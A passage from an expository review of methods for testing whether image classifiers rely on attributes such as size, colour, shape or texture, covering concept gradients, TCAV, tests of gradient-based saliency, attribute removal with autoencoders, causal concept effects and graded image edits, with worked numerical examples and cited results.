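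The bird test can't distinguish between these explanations. Retraining the attribute model from several random starts would help, because noisy joint values would vary widely between runs. Bai and colleagues trained with five random seeds and found that the attribute gradients varied more when they fine-tuned from earlier layers, but they did not report how much the joint values varied.

### Other yardsticks

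Bai and colleagues also applied the method to the medical records of 1,700 heart attack patients. One model predicted death from 112 measurements and facts about a patient's history, and others predicted complications from the same inputs. The average concept gradient was highest for a second heart attack (3.47) and chronic heart failure (3.27), and lowest for angina after the attack (−1.40). These values largely agreed with descriptions of risk in the medical papers they consulted. TCAV, averaged in the same way, gave chronic heart failure −1.26, which fits badly with a death rate of about 40% a year in severe cases. But for rupture of the heart muscle, which one of the quoted papers describes as usually fatal, TCAV gave its highest value, 6.52, while the concept gradient was only 1.62. Agreement with medical papers would show that a result is plausible, but it wouldn't show that the model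 works that way.

A stricter test uses an attribute that is visible but irrelevant by design. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes a network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their direction, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to direction, so it may really have responded slightly to colour. The concept gradient could do better here if one reports its size, but not if one only counts how often it is positive, as the bird test does for each species.

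*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests attribute scores by masking each attribute in 100 images, averaging the drop in the predicted probability of a class, and checking whether a method ranks the attributes in the same order. The paper's own method works in a similar way, which gives it an advantage over TCAV and the other method tested. Still, masking measures the classifier's response rather than the bird's description. It suits attributes that occupy a definite part of the picture, such as a beak or a striped wing, but it can't be used for size because a mask can't hide a bird's size without hiding the bird.

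## Tests of whether pixel gradients reflect what a classifier uses

If the classifier's gradient is a poor guide to what the classifier uses, all the measures described so far are unreliable, even with a good attribute function. Several studies have tested the gradient on its own by using it to score pixels rather than attributes.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, although it changes the gradient of each logit.

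We can give the two-pixel classifier a second class whose logit is always 0. For the image (1, 2), the logits are then 5 and 0, and the first class has a probability of 99.3%. If we add −4x₂ to both logits, they become 3x₁ − 3x₂ and −4x₂, which are −3 and −8 for this image. They still differ by 5, so the probability is still 99.3%. The probabilities for every other image also stay the same. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (3, 1) to (3, −3). Its alignment with brightness falls from 0.8 to 0, its alignment with contrast rises from 0.2 to 1, and the concept gradient for brightness falls from 2 to 0.

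Differentiating the log-odds between the two classes avoids the problem. The log-odds is the first logit minus the second, so the added function cancels and the gradient is (3, 1) in both versions. A binary classifier with a single output also avoids the problem, because its one logit is already the log-odds and adding −4x₂ to it would change the predictions.

Using the log-odds does not prevent every problem. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid wave to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) to the log-odds changes it by at most 0.001, but makes the second entry of the gradient vary between −9 and 11. Where that entry is −9, the concept gradient for brightness is −3 instead of 2. Real networks are unlikely to contain a wave this regular, but high accuracy doesn't rule out similarly small, rapid variations.

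Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients often look sensible because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. Following a logit's gradient would then lead towards more typical images of that class. They tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They started from random images, followed the gradient to raise one class's logit, and then checked whether a separate classifier could recognise the class.

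| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit image model pushed towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit image model pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on the length of the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the networks in the second and fourth rows identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, even when the ordinary network classified the altered images. A gradient can therefore pass such a test because it reflects the structure of the images, even if it reveals little about the network being studied.

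### Training on the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients

Saliency maps rest on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested it with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
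2. Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and subtract the accuracy on the bottom pixels from the accuracy on the top pixels.

A positive result means that the pixels with large gradients contain more information about the label. A random ranking gives zero on average.

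For simple fully connected networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothes. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%. In those cases, the pixels a saliency map would show as most important were less useful than those it would show as least important.

Adversarially trained networks did much better, with positive results on all four datasets at every k below 100%. These networks learn to classify training images that an algorithm has altered, within a small limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. Shah and colleagues also tried three other network designs on CIFAR-10. At k = 20%, ordinary training gave about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

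Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that blurring the importance maps can change scores from this kind of test, even though blurring adds no information about the network. Some of the advantage of adversarially trained networks could therefore come from the shape of their maps.

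### A digit and an irrelevant patch

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels were relevant. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

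Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Ordinary networks still had large gradients in both blocks, while adversarially trained networks had large gradients only around the digit.

The proposed explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image is also large where other images have their informative pixels. To test it, Shah and colleagues made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on this version had large gradients only in the top block. The researchers also checked whether the stray gradients were left over from the random initial weights, but gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

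They proved a related result for inputs made of many blocks, with the signal in a single block somewhere in the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. This gradient distinguishes blocks that could contain the signal from blocks that never do, but does not show which block contains it in a given image.

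The gradient is correct about the network here. It measures how the score responds to changes such as drawing part of a digit over the pattern, which might well change the score. But it would be wrong to conclude that the pattern contributed to the existing prediction.

Other attribution methods don't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues found the same leakage with integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion, among others. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) also found it with integrated gradients, and reports that a fast, one-step form of adversarial training did not fully suppress it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found substantial leakage in an accurate network, and reduced it by editing the network using a single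 cleaned image.

### How much of the gradient lies along the data manifold

A large part of a gradient can also correspond to changes that never occur in realistic images. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues measured the size of this part in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022). Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so they used autoencoders to make datasets with a known manifold.

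An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into k numbers, and a decoder, which turns k numbers back into an image. The decoder's possible outputs lie on a surface with at most k dimensions. The decoder's derivatives with respect to the k numbers give the directions along this surface at each image, known as the surface's tangent space there. Bordt and colleagues generated new 32 by 32 pixel images of handwritten digits from k = 10 numbers. For CIFAR-10, they passed the photographs through an autoencoder with k = 144 and used the reconstructions.

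They trained classifiers on these images, projected each gradient onto the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. A random direction scores about √(k/d), where d is the number of pixels, or 0.1 for the digits. In the two-pixel example, the realistic images lie along (1, 2), and the gradient (3, 1) scores √(1/2), or about 0.71, which is the value the formula gives for a random direction.

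For the digits, the average ratio was 0.31 for the raw gradient and 0.40 for input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. These are ratios of lengths, so they must be squared before they are compared with an alignment score. A ratio of 0.31 means that about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold.

Input × gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all scored higher than the raw gradient on all six datasets. Input × gradient scored highest on the digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad on chest X-rays and images of the retina. Part of the improvement may be trivial, because multiplying by the image removes the gradient from black pixels, which would probably bring any map of a white digit closer to the manifold, whatever the network had learned.

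In a user study, people chose input × gradient over the raw gradient 217 times to 36 when asked which better highlighted the object in a photograph. This result is better evidence of how the maps look to people than of what the network uses. Bordt and colleagues note that a random direction in the tangent space looks structured but has nothing to do with the classifier. Their 2023 workshop version accordingly proposes only that alignment with the manifold makes a map look meaningful to people, whereas the 2022 paper also called such maps more explanatory.

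An accurate classifier's gradients don't necessarily align with the manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem for which a classifier that makes no errors has gradients along the manifold for almost half of the images and perpendicular to it for almost half. In their experiment with digits, the gradients' alignment started at chance level, rose quickly during training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

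### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training prevented this late decline and raised the average ratio for digits from 0.31 to 0.68. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They prove that, for very small random changes, a gradient lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the network responds little to changes that lead off it. Training for robustness discourages all responses, but the network must keep some responses along the manifold to tell the classes apart. It can lose the others without becoming less accurate.

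Their experiments with CIFAR-10 fit this account. As they strengthened the robustness training, the classifier's response to changes off the manifold fell, while its response to changes along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, the response along the manifold fell too, accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients looked less like the structure of the images.

### Saturation and abrupt changes in slope

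A gradient can also be near zero even when the classifier depends heavily on an attribute, a problem called saturation. Saturation affects probabilities near 0 or 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily outweigh the gradient of the loss when a network is highly confident. Using the log-odds avoids this kind of saturation.

Using the log-odds does not help when saturation occurs inside the network. Suppose the two-pixel score is capped at 4. Without the cap, the image (1, 2) would score 5, so the gradient there is (0, 0). The concept gradient is therefore 0 and the alignment score is undefined, even though darkening the image enough would lower the score. The path that Jin and colleagues follow to the decision boundary cannot start from this image, because the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would detect the dependence, but the result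 would depend on that baseline.

Some layers, such as max-pooling, also make the gradient jump. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the other values have a gradient of zero. For the function max(x₁, x₂) with the right pixel x₂ fixed at 2, raising the left pixel x₁ from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the gradient from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and its alignment with the left pixel from 0 to 1. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies max-pooling as a main source of fine-grained noise in gradients and finds less of this noise with average pooling. The comparison in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) includes gradient methods with this noise filtered out.

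Filters that move two pixels at a time cause a regular pattern in the gradients instead. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. If the score is the sum of the filter's outputs, one pixel in every block of four has a gradient of −1 and the other three have 1, whatever the image shows.

### Recent tests on transformers

Many current vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and on seven models that use attention. The table gives results for five of the models on 1,000 photographs. "On object" is the share of a heatmap's total that falls on the object. A random map would score 0.18. "Instability" measures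 how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

| Model | Raw gradient: on object | Raw gradient: instability | SmoothGrad: on object | SmoothGrad: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 2.69 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

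Raw gradients were worse on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, and on Swin-B, but not on MobileViT-v2, which combines attention with convolution, or on EfficientViT-B1, which uses a simpler form of attention. The models also differ in size, so their designs may not fully explain the difference in results. A map that falls on the object can also be wrong, since the classifier may really use the background. Nishankar and colleagues included a measure of whether the scores predict changes in the output, but its averages were all close to zero and it did not distinguish between the methods.

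*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in gradient-based maps for ViT-B/16, matching the model's patches. *LibraGrad* (2024) attributes poor results on transformers to an imbalance in how gradients pass back through the layers, rather than to attention. Its evidence is that correcting the imbalance also helped a model without attention. But the corrected gradient is no longer the true derivative of the score, so it could not simply replace ∇f in the formula for the concept gradient.

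*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM and found that a small transformer's score fell no faster than when pixels were removed in random order. Grad-CAM did no better on convolutional networks in the same study, so the failure is not specific to transformers. The recent tests are further reason for caution about raw gradients, especially on standard transformers, but they do not overturn the earlier findings.

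### Consequences for measuring attributes

None of these studies measured an attribute, so their implications for size or colour are inferred. The logit problem has the clearest implication, because the TCAV score for "zebra" uses only that class's logit. Adding the same function of the hidden activations to every logit could therefore change the score without changing any prediction. Using the log-odds of "zebra" against all other classes would avoid this.

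Fine-grained noise should affect the alignment score more than the concept gradient. For example, when all four pixels in each block of an image are equal, the classifier with the 2 by 2 filter gives a score of exactly half the total brightness. The concept gradient for brightness is correctly 0.5, but the alignment score is only 0.25 because the pattern in the gradient increases the gradient's length. A low alignment score therefore doesn't prove that a classifier mainly uses other attributes. Such noise could account for part of the gradient that the three tumour attributes left unexplained, although the network's average pooling should limit the effect.

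Feature leakage matters most for attributes such as tumour extent, whose gradient lies mostly in the black background. If tumours appear in different parts of the frame, the network may respond to a brighter background as if a tumour were there. The alignment score for extent would then partly measure sensitivity to a second tumour rather than to a larger one.

A concept gradient can be wrong even when the classifier's gradient lies entirely along the manifold. In the two-pixel example, the classifier x₁ + 2x₂ has such a gradient and gives every realistic image the same score as 3x₁ + x₂. Its concept gradients are 1.5 for brightness and −0.5 for contrast, but along the realistic images its score changes by 5/3 per unit of brightness and −5 per unit of contrast. Projecting the attributes' gradients onto the manifold gives the correct rates for both classifiers, so correcting the attribute's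 gradient matters more here than correcting the classifier's.

Adversarial training also produces a different classifier. If a hospital wants to know whether its existing network depends on tumour size, it cannot rely on the cleaner gradient of an adversarially trained replacement, because the replacement may use size differently.

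## Hippocampal volume and nucleus colour, measured by removing the attribute

Feature leakage, noise and the choice of logit all affect the classifier's gradient. Jin and colleagues (2024) avoid these problems by using only the attribute's gradient. They change the test images until the attribute has the same value in all of them, then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

### Removing a linear attribute

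The simplest attribute is a weighted sum of the pixels, g(x) = v · x, where v has unit length. Replacing x with

x − (x · v)v

subtracts the part of the image that lies along v. The attribute is then zero in every image, and nothing perpendicular to v has changed. One can also move each image along v to some other common value, such as the average.

This can go wrong even in the two-pixel example. Suppose again that the classifier outputs "positive" when 3x₁ + x₂ exceeds 10, and that the test set contains a negative image (1, 2) and a positive image (3, 6). Their average brightness is 6. Moving both images along the gradient (1, 1) to that brightness gives (2.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 4.5), with scores of 11 and 9. Both classifications are then wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, whereas removing all information about the class would leave it at about 50%.

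Neither of the new images is realistic, because the right pixel is no longer twice as bright as the left. Their contrasts are still −1 and −3, so one can still tell which image was originally brighter. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the removal method of that name, shows that a concept is hidden from every linear detector exactly when the altered data have zero covariance with it. Projection along the attribute's own gradient usually leaves some covariance. Moving both images along the line of realistic images instead turns each into (2, 4), which makes the covariance zero and the accuracy 50%.

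### Following the gradient inside an autoencoder

For a non-linear attribute, the gradient changes from image to image. One can take a small step along the gradient, recompute it and repeat until the attribute reaches the chosen value. In pixel space, this produces the distorted ellipse described in the first section. When image moments define the aspect ratio, the gradient of the aspect ratio is largest at pixels far from the ellipse. The steps therefore brighten some distant background pixels and darken others, which changes the computed ratio more than the ellipse's outline.

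Jin and colleagues keep the images realistic with a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which encodes each image as a short list of numbers z. During training, random noise is added to z, and a penalty keeps the values of z close to a standard normal distribution, so similar lists decode to similar images. The removal procedure has five steps:

1. Encode the image as z and decode z to get a reconstruction x′.
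2. Check whether g(x′) is above or below the common value, which is the dataset's average.
3. Compute Jᵀ∇g(x′), where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. This is the attribute's gradient with respect to z.
4. Move z a small step along this gradient if the attribute is too low, or against it if the attribute is too high, and decode again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attribute reaches or passes the common value.

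To a first approximation, each step moves the image along JJᵀ∇g. If the decoder were linear and the numbers in z were uncorrelated with equal spread, this would be the direction in which images differ, on average, when the attribute differs, which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern. Removal along it would then satisfy the condition from *LEACE*. Real decoders are nonlinear, so this holds only roughly.

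### Ellipses, hippocampi and nuclei

Jin and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first contains 10,000 drawings of white ellipses that vary in position, size, angle and aspect ratio, in two classes that differ only in aspect ratio. The second contains MRI scans of the hippocampi of 925 people, and the task is to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The third contains 12,000 cell nuclei from colon tissue, 2,000 of each of six types. In the scans and the nucleus images, the researchers blacked out the background and blurred the rest.

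They trained a convolutional classifier and a VAE for each dataset and averaged the results over five splits into training and test images. As a baseline, they removed ten random attributes, each a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives balanced accuracy for Alzheimer's disease and accuracy for everything else.

| Test images | Ellipses | Alzheimer's disease | Nucleus type |
|---|---|---|---|
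| Original | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.606 |
| Reconstructed, nothing removed | 0.854 | 0.816 | 0.581 |
| Random attribute removed | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.524 |
| Size or volume removed | 0.812 | 0.530 | 0.449 |
| Aspect ratio removed | 0.494 | 0.798 | 0.519 |
| Horizontal position removed | 0.770 | – | – |
| Vertical position removed | 0.750 | – | – |
| Brightness removed | – | 0.806 | – |
| Saturation removed | – | – | 0.468 |
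| Hue removed | – | – | 0.482 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

We can test the method on the ellipses because we know which attribute separates the classes. Removing aspect ratio reduced accuracy to chance, as it should. Removing vertical position, which doesn't separate the classes, reduced accuracy to 0.750, 3.6 percentage points below the baseline. Jin and colleagues treat this as similar to the baseline, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of dependence.

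In the Alzheimer's experiment, removing volume lowered accuracy almost to chance, whereas removing aspect ratio or brightness left it within two points of the baseline. The nucleus results are less clear. Removing size, saturation or hue lowered accuracy by 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2 points respectively, relative to the baseline, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses all three. The drop for hue is only slightly larger than the false alarm for vertical position, although the nucleus results varied less between divisions of the data.

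Accuracy on the nuclei also stayed far above chance after each removal. The classifier may combine several attributes, or one may substitute for another. If hue and saturation provide much of the same information, removing either alone understates how much the classifier depends on colour. Removing both would test this.

Jin and colleagues repeated the Alzheimer's experiment without the VAE, following the volume gradient in pixel space. Accuracy fell only to 0.772 and varied more between data splits. They suggest that the altered scans had left the data manifold, making the network's behaviour less predictable. The pixel changes may also have altered the computed volume without moving the outline of the hippocampus much, as happens with the aspect ratio of the ellipse.

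### Other attributes that change along the path

An edit that stays on the manifold can still change more than one attribute. Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images outputs "positive" when the left pixel exceeds 2 and doesn't use the right pixel. Setting the right pixel to its average of 4 while staying on the line of realistic images also sets the left pixel to 2. Both test images become (2, 4) and accuracy falls to 50%, so the classifier appears to depend on the right pixel even though it doesn't use it.

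Similarly, the Alzheimer's result shows that the network depends on volume or on something that changed along with it, such as the shape of the hippocampus. Jin and colleagues expect the VAE to preserve an image's other characteristics. They report that removal reduced the spread of volume to less than 2% of its original value, but they don't report how much aspect ratio or brightness changed. Measuring both before and after removal would be an easy way to check whether the VAE preserved them.

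*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect such side effects in brain scans. It tested six generative models trained to change the volume of one brain region and keep the others constant. The models generally came close to the requested volume but also changed other regions. For example, shrinking the parietal lobe also enlarged the frontal lobe. These models take the desired volumes as inputs instead of following a gradient, so the result applies only indirectly to Jin and colleagues' method.

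Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, had a similar problem with generated faces, which also looked more masculine when they shortened the hair. They removed this side effect by making the direction for hair length perpendicular to the directions for other attributes. They also asked people to rate every generated image for seven attributes and how fake it looked, so that they could adjust for any changes that remained. This approach only works for attributes that someone has thought to list.

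The path also depends on how the VAE stores an image. Suppose one number in z is the logarithm of a rectangle's width and another is the logarithm of its height. The logarithm of its area is their sum, so each step changes both equally and the rectangle keeps its shape. If the second number is instead half the logarithm of the height, the logarithm of the height changes four times as fast as the logarithm of the width, so removing area also changes the rectangle's shape.

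Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, correct for this by measuring each step by how much it changes the decoded data, so the path doesn't depend on how the model stores the data. They also penalise steps where the decoder is uncertain, because ordinary gradient steps can reach values of z unlike any seen in training. In their test on a curved surface with a hole in it, ordinary steps strayed from the data. They wanted to change a classifier's prediction, and their other tests used financial and census records, so nobody has shown that the correction would improve the removal of image attributes.

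### What the autoencoder loses

Reconstruction alone lowered the nucleus classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points. The baseline accounts for this loss, because the images with a random attribute removed also pass through the VAE. But the baseline can't restore details that the VAE fails to reproduce. Sun and colleagues found that a basic VAE blurred fine anatomy in brain scans, while a version that stores information at several resolutions reproduced it almost perfectly. That version still changed regions it was meant to preserve, so a sharper autoencoder alone would not prevent unintended changes.

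Blurring the hippocampi and nuclei beforehand probably made them easier to reproduce, but it also removed fine texture. The results therefore describe classifiers of blurred images, and the method would be hard to apply to a classifier that relies on texture.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that training the VAE requires a large sample and that the attribute must have a gradient. The tumour collection in their earlier paper had only 298 patients, which may be too few.

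### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compare outputs instead of accuracies. For a concept C that is either present or absent, they define the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here f is a probability and E is an average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means forcing the concept to be present while keeping everything else the same, which differs from selecting images that already contain it. The definition assumes this change is possible, but it may not be if two concepts exclude each other.

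Their simplest test used a network that tells horizontal bars from vertical ones. They generated the images themselves, so they could redraw any bar in the other colour and compute CaCE exactly. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, the effect of colour was 0.00, but colour had a TCAV score of 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the effect was 0.58, so the network had learned to use colour.

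For images that nobody can redraw, Goyal and colleagues train a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes the concept as an extra input. Decoding the same latent code z with the concept present and then absent gives two images to compare. For the bars, they estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.59 this way, close to the exact values. They warn that the decoder can also learn to change correlated concepts. As a check, they measured the effect of a random label unrelated to the images and got 0.003.

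Jin and colleagues extended CaCE to continuous attributes by comparing a low value with a high one. With the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ellipse classifier had a CaCE of 0.916 for aspect ratio and 0.315 for size, although size did not separate the classes. They suggest this may be partly because the conditional VAE often misses the requested attribute value. They also point out that the choice of values affects the score unpredictably. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead raised the score from 0.315 to 0.47 for ellipse size and from 0.407 to 0.885 for hippocampal volume.

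The score for size could also be correct. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 4 or −4 depending on the class, plus a contribution from size that ranges from −3 to 3. The sign always matches the class, so every classification is correct, and removing size would not change that. But increasing an ellipse of the first class from the smallest size to the largest raises the log-odds from 1 to 7 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.999. The probability rises by the same amount for the other class, so the CaCE of size is 0.27. An attribute can therefore affect a classifier's outputs without improving its accuracy. Removing the attribute could raise accuracy if the classifier's use of it causes errors.

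CaCE can miss a dependence too. If an attribute raises the probability in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average effect is zero.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Standard image filters can also suppress an attribute, without any gradient or generative model. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses them to re-examine the claim that convolutional networks favour texture over shape. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. Burgert and colleagues argue that this measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, and that it may rely on different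 cues in ordinary photographs.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and suppressed one kind of information at a time:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

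Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Classifier | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
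| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT, a transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on images with captions | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that modern training reduces the reliance on local shape. Part of the effect of shuffling comes from the edges it creates between pieces. When they drew the edges of an 8 by 8 grid over intact photographs, the relative accuracy of the basic ResNet50 fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 when they shuffled the pieces.

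Reliance also varied with the subject of the images. Converting medical images to greyscale caused large losses on most datasets, which fits the evidence that the nucleus classifier uses hue and saturation. For satellite and aerial images, suppressing texture had a large effect.

Burgert and colleagues compare datasets by subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing, and the same calculation helps to compare the removal experiments. With accuracy on the reconstructed images as the baseline, the Alzheimer's network kept 9% of its above-chance accuracy after volume was removed. The nucleus classifier kept 68% after size was removed and 86% after a random attribute was removed.

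### Whether the suppressions were equally strong

Suppressing shape may have caused larger losses than suppressing texture simply because Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape more strongly. In their measurements, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left 18% of the shape information and all of the texture, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed image features separates the 16 categories before and after each alteration. They then compared alterations that reduced this separation by similar amounts, using Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, so they reached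 the opposite conclusion, that these networks relied more on texture.

The matching may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. In a pilot test without matching, ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, and three of the other four networks also did worse under blur. Gaussian blur damages shape more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from shape. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and measurements they chose.

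Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, addressed the dispute with new images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet50's combined sensitivity to the two cues, so neither dominated. On the 2019 images, the network's preference for texture was 0.77, but people often disagreed about which textures those images showed, so that figure is hard to interpret. The evidence for a strong texture bias is therefore weaker than it once seemed, but the newer studies have conflicting results on whether shape matters more.

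Unequal strength could also affect the Alzheimer's result. Removing a random attribute did not reduce the network's accuracy there, perhaps because it hardly changed the scans. If volume is one of the main ways hippocampi differ, setting it to the average would change the scans much more. A stricter baseline would use random attributes whose removal changes the scans as much as removing volume does.

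## Fur colour and skin patches, measured by editing the attribute step by step

Removing an attribute by following its gradient requires an attribute function, and nobody has one for the colour of a dog's fur in an arbitrary photograph. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), instead change the attribute with an image editor that follows written instructions. They make many versions of one photograph in which, for example, the fur gets gradually darker, then run each version through the classifier and measure how much the output changes from one to the next. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works without access to the weights.

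### How an editor produces a graded series

The editor is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little predicted noise at a time. With a technique called classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise twice at each stage, once with the instruction c and once without it, and combines the predictions as

e(without c) + s × (e(with c) − e(without c)).

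The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the editor ignores the instruction, at s = 1 it uses the prediction made with the instruction, and larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect. If the editor predicts 0.2 for one number without the instruction and 0.3 with it, the result is 0.3 at s = 1 and 1.2 at s = 10.

For a light-furred dog, Penzel and Denzler used the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 images. A second scale controls how closely each image resembles the original. They kept it fixed because it mainly affected how high s had to be before the classifier's prediction changed.

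They argue that the editor learns to interpolate between states of an attribute. But scales above 1 extrapolate beyond the model's prediction, so training does not guarantee that the fur darkens evenly along the series.

### From a series of outputs to one number

The property gradient is the change in the classifier's output per step of the series. For each image except the first and last, Penzel and Denzler estimate it as half the difference between the outputs for the next and previous images. At the two ends, they use the difference from the only neighbour's output. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the mean of the gradients' absolute values. A score of 0.01 means a probability changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

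Suppose five images give outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The absolute property gradients are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, so the score is 0.11.

With only two images, both property gradients equal the difference between the two outputs, and the score is the absolute value of that difference. The average score over many photographs is the causal concept effect, calculated with absolute differences instead of signed ones.

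Even with more images, the score adds little information beyond the first and last outputs if the output only rises or only falls. The absolute values then add up to the total change plus half of the first step and half of the last. In a long series with small steps at the ends, the score is therefore close to the total change divided by the number of images.

The score is more useful than a comparison of the two ends when the output rises and then falls. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a classifier that estimates age from a photograph of a young person with brown hair. Changing the hair to grey might raise the estimated age, but changing it to white might not, since some young people bleach their hair. If the probability of "old" rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 over five steps and returns to 0.1 over the next five, the difference between the first and last probabilities is 0, but the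 score is about 0.15.

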